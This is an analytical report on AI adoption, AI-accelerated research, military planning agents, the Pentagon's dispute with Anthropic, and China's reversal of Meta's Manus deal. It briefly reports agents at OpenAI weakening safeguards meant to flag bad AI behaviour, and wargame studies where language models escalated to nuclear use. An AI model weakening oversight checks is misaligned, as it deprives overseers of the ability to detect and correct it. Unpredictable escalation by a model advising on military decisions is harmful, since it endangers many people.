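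Some of that rise came from changes that affected everyone at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after that developer started using it with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 to 18%, and neither result is clearly distinguishable from zero. However, these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

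The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61 and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. This is limited evidence that quality held up, because developers revert only the faults that someone notices, and human review became thinner over the same period. Each reviewer's load doubled, the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

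More code does not necessarily mean more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

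Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. This is low. Take a single stage with two equally important inputs, code *C* and human checking *H*, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

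Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while checking stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights produce a similar ceiling as long as people have to do the checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people were already handing some of the checking to automated tools, which reviewed about 84% of changes by the end.

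### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it throughout its economy, regardless of who invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine-based manufacturing across many industries and trained many ordinary engineers to use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations have to change before they benefit much. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit them.

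If this is right, keeping the best model from a rival for six months does little economic harm, because the rival's companies could not have made much use of it in that time.

The study by He and colleagues mostly supports the argument. The company paid for AI tools without limits and still took ten months to double its output. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Adoption raised output by about 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones. The newer projects' more modern technology could also explain some of that difference. AI users showed no clear extra gain over non-users after any of three major model releases, but this result is imprecise because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the final release.

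Skill may matter too. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million code contributions. It found that less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains. A study by He and colleagues, however, found similar gains at most levels of seniority.

Demirer and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. Commits rose by about 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% with agents that work alone. The effects also tracked the timing of major model launches. A country that spread only the oldest tools, however thoroughly, would have missed most of these gains. Adoption was also much faster than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor describe. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests written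 by AI rose from almost zero to about 90% in little more than a year. Software may be a poor guide to other industries, though, because developers already do all their work on computers and can test the results.

Neither study compares countries, so neither can show whether diffusion determines which countries become more powerful. The argument is also about broad economic strength, which some uses of agents don't require. For example, an intelligence service can use a strong model against a rival's network even if no factory in its country uses one.

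### China's AI Plus targets

China's government has set numerical targets for AI adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. In January 2026 the industry ministry and seven other agencies added a manufacturing plan with a target of 1,000 high-quality industrial agents by 2027.

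Progress is hard to judge because the AI Plus plan does not define its penetration rate. The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the country's official internet statistics, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up from 249 million a year earlier. The count includes anyone who has used a generative AI product, even a chatbot that only answers questions, so the share who use agents is presumably much lower. It also does not distinguish light users from heavy ones, and He and colleagues found large gains only among heavy users.

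The targets suggest that Beijing, like Ding, sees the competition at least partly as a contest to put AI to work across the economy. The same plan calls for progress in basic research and in the models themselves, so the targets do not mean that Beijing has given up on leading models. Adoption targets suit a country with less access to advanced chips, because a company can build a useful agent on a model some months behind the best.

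### What OpenAI measured in its own research

In AI research, diffusion is much less of an obstacle because the companies that build the models are also their first users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how well agents do real tasks that the company's researchers give them, unlike METR's time-horizon tasks, which everyone attempts under the same conditions. OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need and reports the share that agents completed without human intervention.

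According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could have a large effect on these numbers. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of simple tasks and 12% of hard ones. If one in six of its tasks is simple, it completes 23% of them. If researchers learn what it is good at and half its tasks are simple, it completes 46%, even though it has not improved. Researchers who come to trust an agent may instead give it harder work, and its success rate would then understate its improvement.

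OpenAI's figures for particular kinds of work differ enough to make this a serious concern. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Monitoring probably suits agents because the warning signs are often known in advance. Code for running a model has to be correct, fast and compatible with many other parts of a large system.

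An agent that does not finish a task alone may still save time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that, in OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The report's success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they did not cover everything that researchers had delegated.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400, up 62% from September, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Daily use at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000, more than double the September figure. But OpenAI runs the models itself and does not pay list prices. The totals can also rise without agents doing more work, because staff switch to a more expensive model or an agent uses more text to do the same job.

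Running time has similar problems as a measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours of agent running time. An agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds as much to this total as one that makes a discovery in the same time. OpenAI also found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power by then, so the agents' contribution is unclear.

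None of these figures measures whether agents choose good research questions. Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". When OpenAI asked who had come up with ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage over agents in coming up with ideas.

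In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research "intern", which handles well-defined tasks under human direction, some lasting several days. It aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

A better test is whether models are improving faster than before. To find out, METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

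Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

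The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Alternative methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind on which agents do best. METR did not run a controlled experiment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors, so outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80%.

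Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. By this index, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and leading a quarter of the work does not necessarily make the whole project a quarter faster.

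### Whether a lead would be decisive

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build its own successor. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, treats it as a spectrum. The spectrum ranges from AI companies using their models to write code, which they have done for years, to models building their successors with no human help, which is not yet possible.

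Rhodium Group describes two camps in Washington's debate over controls on China. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think that full self-improvement could give the leader a decisive advantage. They believe the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing power, and that delay could give China the decisive advantage instead. They also argue that Washington can safely slow its own riskiest AI development only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until resigning in November, and other technology figures regard self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. They expect tighter controls to push China towards making its own chips, whereas the United States could otherwise keep it dependent on American ones. Both camps have commercial interests, since controls could hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and would reduce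 Nvidia's sales.

The case for a decisive lead depends on research speeding up repeatedly, so a single doubling of speed, such as METR may have found, would not be enough. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought explain when research would keep speeding up. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The outcome then depends on *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, taking about a fifth less time at *r* = 1.5. If *r* is below 1, progress slows, and at *r* = 0.75 each doubling takes about a quarter longer. Eth and Davidson think *r* could well be above 1, but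 they have to estimate it from years in which people did the research.

Even then, a follower might not fall further behind in time. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another and its research speed doubles when its models reach a certain level. The second lab reaches that level six months later and speeds up too. It is still six months behind, but labs now make twice as much progress in six months, so the gap in ability has doubled. If research keeps accelerating, the gap in ability keeps growing while the delay stays the same. How much this matters to a state depends on what a rival can do with the gap. On AISI's hardened network, one generation of models succeeded where the previous one had failed.

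The follower also needs enough chips to keep up, and Rhodium Group estimates that the United States has several times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use. But the follower can shorten the delay through published methods, hiring and distillation.

The case for gradual gains rests on the parts of research that agents cannot easily speed up. A training experiment that occupies thousands of chips for two weeks will still take two weeks if an agent designed it. Additional AI researchers would then spend more time waiting for chips, just as extra code waits for human review in Demirer and colleagues' model. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI developers to estimate how far research effort can replace computing power. In one version of their model, the two are substitutes, which would make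 rapid self-improvement easier. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of leading experiments, each is of little use without the other.

Direct tests of agents as researchers have had mixed results. In a July note, METR (2026) described preliminary attempts to have agents improve the training of NanoGPT, a small language model often used in such experiments. METR measured the agents' ability in dollars of spending and, after more than $10,000 of runs, put their "expenditure horizon" at between $0 and $3,000. But this was one small task, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

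Checking results also takes time. In October OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find such an error by reading the argument, and computers can check formal proofs, but testing a claim that a new training method works better may require another expensive training run. Agents can also interfere with the checks. OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

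These limits could loosen, since agents may eventually do much of the checking and better software can get more out of each experiment. The evidence so far is consistent with a substantial speed-up with people still in charge. METR's estimate covers too short a period to tell whether the speed-up is accelerating.

The dispute over self-improvement also affects the case for chip controls. If experiments limit the pace of research, a decisive lead is less likely, but denying a rival chips can slow its research more. If clever software can replace experiments, a leader may pull ahead quickly, but a rival has more ways to make up for a shortage of chips.

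## Agents in military planning and command

Officers in a military headquarters spend much of their time writing plans, sorting intelligence reports and working out how to move fuel and ammunition. An agent can attempt all of this, because the work is largely reading, calculating and drafting. But a planner, unlike a programmer, has no quick way to test whether the result works.

Software of this kind is not an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that finds a radar station and dives into it unaided meets that definition, but an agent that reads reports about the station and recommends bombing it leaves the decision to a person.

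Planning agents and autonomous weapons could overlap in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the damage. Suppose an agent searches drone footage, lists 100 targets, matches each with an aircraft and drafts the orders. An officer with an hour to approve the list has 36 seconds per target. The agent has then done most of the target selection, even though the decision is formally the officer's. If a commander drops the approval step and sends the orders straight to armed drones, the agent and the drones together form an autonomous weapon, even if nobody designed the agent to be part of one.

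### The American programme

Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025, is the best-known American project to use agents for planning. The contractor, Scale AI, was to combine its own agents with Microsoft's language models and Lattice, a program from the arms company Anduril that merges data from drones and other sensors. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific and European commands would get it first. Defense One (2025) reported that it was meant to help them develop campaigns, allocate resources across a region and assess strategy. The announcement also promised "agent-based wargaming", but in military simulation that phrase often refers to a much older technique, in which simulated units follow programmed rules.

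There is less evidence of actual use. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that the Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual tabletop exercise against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, called it the staff's first use of such tools. He spoke before the exercise, so this shows that the command was ready to try Thunderforge but not that the tool produced good plans.

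The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 gave agents a larger role. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader and an aggressive timetable. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop and test agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to executing the kill chain (the steps that lead directly to an attack). Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that this was the Pentagon's third AI strategy in four years. A new set of projects is therefore weak evidence of what soldiers will receive.

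The most widely used system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which displays battlefield information on a digital map. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command used it by March 2026, when the deputy defence secretary moved to give it stable long-term funding. Maven can contain language models, and Anthropic's Claude sorted and analysed intelligence inside it, but Maven is not itself an agent. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the US military confirmed using such tools in the conflict and said that people made the final decisions. "Advanced AI tools" could mean anything from image recognition to an agent that drafts strike plans. The public evidence shows wide use of AI for analysis, but very little use of agents that carry out long planning tasks with little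 supervision.

### What Chinese procurement records show

Much of what outsiders know about China's programme comes from notices in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) asks companies for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a Georgetown University centre, examines thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted systems to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and merge data from many sources, so that it could decide faster and strike more precisely.

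Later notices are for systems that run on DeepSeek, a family of Chinese open-weight models. One is for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Such a system could be another link between planning software and weapons.

A procurement request shows what a unit wants to buy, but not whether a supplier delivered it or whether it worked. The most sensitive purchases presumably never appear in public. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an essay by three CSET researchers who know these records well. They nevertheless think China has gone beyond requests, and found that the PLA is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets.

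PLA experts see a more ambitious role for DeepSeek, as an evolving architecture that could run through the whole system of command, communications, intelligence and surveillance, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025). Chinese military institutions are still debating its value. They may have a particular reason to want help with command, since the PLA's own press has complained for years about the "five incapables", a list of things that some officers cannot do, including judging a situation and making operational decisions.

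China also appears to regard military agents as worth protecting, since its draft export list would ban the export of agents built for defence.

### Speed, options and staff numbers

Supporters of these systems expect headquarters to decide faster, compare more options and need fewer people. In the most dramatic claim, Chinese researchers said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters reported this in *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* but could not verify it. The human figure is also odd, because planners would have to assess a scenario every 17 seconds without a break, and no staff works that way. It would be more useful to compare the system with officers who study a few promising scenarios closely.

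The US Air Force has run better tests in Nevada, giving software and human crews the same battle-management problems. In 2025 a general who presented early results said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans were viable. If an officer needs five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes 50 minutes, and the crew that wrote three plans by hand may well finish first. Human review became a similar bottleneck at the software company whose developers doubled their output.

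The Air Force reported better results from a later round. Judges found 97% of the best software's options viable and tactically valid, against 48% of those from human crews, who took about 19 minutes. Plans of that quality would need much less checking. But the comparison is between the best of several programs and human crews in general, on problems the organisers had defined in advance. The programs were also specialised decision aids, so the result may not apply to a general-purpose agent that has to work out what the problem is.

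The usual evidence on staff numbers comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which has practised with Maven since 2020. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of CSET reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the efficiency of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI cannot account for the whole difference, because an exercise strains a staff less than a war does, and communications and sensors improved a great deal in those two decades. But given a hundredfold reduction, AI may still have made a large contribution.

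### Errors, deference and escalation

Mistakes can spread through a plan as they do through a program. An agent that misreads the date on a satellite image may correctly calculate fuel, routes and timing for an attack on a place the enemy left a week earlier, and the mistake may not become clear until the attack fails.

Officers make such mistakes too. In the Air Force experiment, fewer than half of the crews' options were viable. A headquarters can also make an agent stop after each stage so that someone can check its sources and assumptions. This should work reasonably well in peacetime, when staffs have months to prepare plans, but it is harder during a battle, when speed matters most.

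People may also approve an AI system's recommendations without really checking them. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely too much on the advice, while those with more knowledge were better at judging when to trust it. This suggests that training helps, but the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and officers differ from them in expertise and work under different pressure. Time may also matter more than training. The 18th Airborne Corps set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

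The worst risk is that AI advice makes a crisis escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) had copies of a language model play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The study tested five models, and all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them.

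These models were playing heads of state, a job no military proposes to give an agent. A model may also treat a nuclear strike in a game as part of a story. Neither study compared the models with people, who sometimes escalate in wargames too. Max Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), giving 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions, and the discussions the models simulated contained little real disagreement. This lack of disagreement is a drawback in a planning assistant, because staffs argue over plans partly to find weaknesses in them.

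Faster analysis could also make war less likely by giving leaders more time to think before they must act, but this depends on how commanders use the time they save. If both sides use it to strike sooner, neither will have more time to think.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make one of its suppliers, an American AI developer, remove limits on what the military could do with the developer's model.

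Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The terms allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce those limits or see how the military used the model.

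That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and that no supplier would hold a veto over the military.

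The two sides were closer on the uses than this suggests. According to Fox News, a Pentagon spokesman said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. They disagreed about who should set the limit. This matters because the Pentagon can change Directive 3000.09, which is its own policy, but needs the supplier's consent to change a contract.

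On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger or as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

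In the official justification for the designation, a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The company also gave the court evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence.

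The courts reached opposite results because the two laws define the risk differently:

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
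| Ruling | For Anthropic: the government unlawfully punished it for its public criticism | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1: a supplier's motive does not matter |

Lin also struck down the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic meant well. It reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

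That reasoning could apply to any developer, since all shape their models through training. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. She read "manipulate" more narrowly, as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion.

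The Pentagon stopped using Claude around the beginning of October, according to a BBC account cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). It had planned to finish removing it by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of so many systems. OpenAI and Google are among the replacement suppliers. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic, and Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April.

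On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Claude will stay out of the Pentagon's systems unless the label is removed.

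A military that downloads an open-weight model under a permissive licence can avoid this kind of dispute. DeepSeek released its R1 model under such a licence in January 2025, so a PLA unit that builds a planning agent on R1 can use it for any purpose without the company's consent.

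## China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI agent company it had bought four months earlier. Manus had started in China but had since moved to Singapore. According to *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O’Melveny, this was the first time China had used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed deal.

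### What Meta was buying

Manus is a general-purpose agent that launched in March 2025 for invited users only. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in 2022. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent could screen CVs, plan trips and analyse stocks, and that co-founder Ji Yichao called it "truly autonomous".

That autonomy depended on other companies' models. Manus relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude, as Liao reports in *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says* (2026). In remarks translated in Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*, a researcher at an institute under MOFCOM described Manus as a kind of manager that works out what the user wants, divides the task and assigns the parts to different language models.

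Meta was therefore buying mainly a scaffold, the 105 employees behind it and customers whose subscriptions brought in more than $100 million a year by December 2025. Manus's founder and chief executive, Xiao Hong, was to become a vice president at Meta. The reported price of roughly $2 billion was about 20 times annual revenue, so Meta was presumably paying mostly for the team and future growth.

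### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus had at least two reasons to leave China. Anthropic does not offer Claude there, which made it hard for Manus to serve Chinese users. American rules in force since January 2025 also restrict US investment in Chinese AI companies. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains that investors who worry about these rules press Chinese startups to close their domestic companies, move key staff abroad and stop serving Chinese customers.

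In April 2025 the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, and that summer Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. Asia Times reports that Manus cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40, relocated those who remained, and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website. A planned partnership with Alibaba's Qwen also ended, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*. Critics call this kind of relocation "Singapore washing".

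On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which most reports put at about $2 billion and one at $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

On January 8, 2026, MOFCOM said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology trade and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that the ministry was considering whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore.

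In late March the Wall Street Journal reported that two Manus executives could not leave China. Asia Times names them as Xiao and Ji and says the authorities had reportedly barred them from leaving. But a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal directory Chambers points out that the newspaper described official guidance, not a formal exit ban. MOFCOM said it was not aware of the matter.

An office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, issued the order on April 27. In a single sentence, the order prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Meta responded that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", as Chan, Leung and Chan report in *China blocks Meta from acquiring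 AI startup Manus* (2026).

### Separating the two companies

*Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened* (Ren, 2026) reports that Meta had already integrated Manus into some of its tools. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026). In August Manus told users that it would delete some of the data created since the purchase, and on September 1 it announced that it was independent again under its founders.

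Manus's business kept growing despite the dispute. Huxiu's *Manus完成超5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元，宣布重返北京大规模招聘* (2026) reports that annual subscription revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million by the end of June. In October Manus raised more than $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion, twice the price Meta had reportedly paid. Tencent, a Chinese technology company and early investor, had taken over Benchmark's stake during the buyback.

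Manus has also renewed its focus on China. All 17 jobs it advertised on the day it announced the funding were in Beijing. ifeng's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026) says the company is forming a team to build a product for the Chinese market and is working with Chinese model developers.

### Why Beijing used investment law

In April 2026 China's export-control catalogue had no specific entry for AI agents or large language models, a gap that MOFCOM's draft list of October 2026 would fill. The closest entry covered technologies such as recommendation algorithms, and Morgan Lewis considers it a poor fit for software that coordinates models and tools. But a lawyer quoted in Caixin Global's *China to Review Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026) thought that restrictions on data analysis and user-preference technology could give the authorities grounds to intervene.

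Export controls also do not let the government reverse a change of ownership. O'Melveny notes that the government could also have tried merger law, but the competition regulator would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasons.

Foreign investment security review has neither problem. Under measures in force since January 2021, companies must notify the authorities before a foreign investor gains "actual control" of a business in fields such as important information technology or key technologies. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that control means owning more than half the shares or otherwise having material influence over matters such as staff, finances or technology. If the investment has already gone ahead, the authorities can order the parties to sell shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment, and the parties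 cannot appeal.

This law was harder to apply to a company in Singapore, because the measures cover investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within China. The order referred to the Manus "project", not to shares in the Singapore company, and the lawyer writing for Chambers infers the likely argument from that word. The argument would be that Meta gained indirect control of a project with its roots in China when it bought the Singapore company, because engineers at a Beijing company built the early version of Manus, and the product, technology and core team stayed largely the same after the move. Chinese commentators call this approach a "look-through" review.

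The weak point in this argument is that Manus had already left China. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that the company Meta bought was not technically within Chinese territory. If nothing remained in China, it is hard to say what Meta had invested in there. A lawyer quoted by the state broadcaster CCTV said the original Chinese business still had some minor operations, but Morgan Lewis says Manus had dissolved it. The order does not resolve this question or specify how strong a connection to China has to be. A founder who writes a prototype in Beijing and builds the rest of the product abroad cannot tell from the order whether a later sale would need approval.

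Meta's claim to have acted lawfully also depends on whether buying a Singapore company counts as investing in China. State-linked commentators say that Meta and Manus broke the rules by failing to notify the authorities, but the companies had to notify them only if the purchase was such an investment.

Some observers doubted that Beijing could enforce the order. *Manus 的結局真相* relays a lawyer's view that it was nearly unenforceable, since China had no jurisdiction over a Singapore company and banks would not help to freeze its accounts. Meta and Manus complied anyway, without explaining why. According to Morgan Lewis, China can apply pressure in such cases through, among other things, the buyer's business interests in China and the founders' personal and family ties there. If Xiao and Ji could not leave the country, that would have added to the pressure.

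### Protecting technology, keeping founders or gaining leverage

The order gave no reasons, so any description of Beijing's motives is partly inference. State-linked commentators came closest to an official explanation. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, quoted specialists who described risks to technology, talent and data. They argued that a Chinese team had developed Manus's algorithms in China and that the sale would put a key technology under foreign control.

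The main objection to this explanation is that a scaffold is too easy to copy to be strategic. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that attention moved from Manus to OpenClaw, an agent whose code anyone can download. More than 100,000 GitHub users starred OpenClaw soon after its release, and OpenAI hired its creator. METR's comparison of two competent scaffolds found only modest differences in scores, which also suggests that a rival would lose little by using a different scaffold. Manus also already relied on an American model, which was its strongest component.

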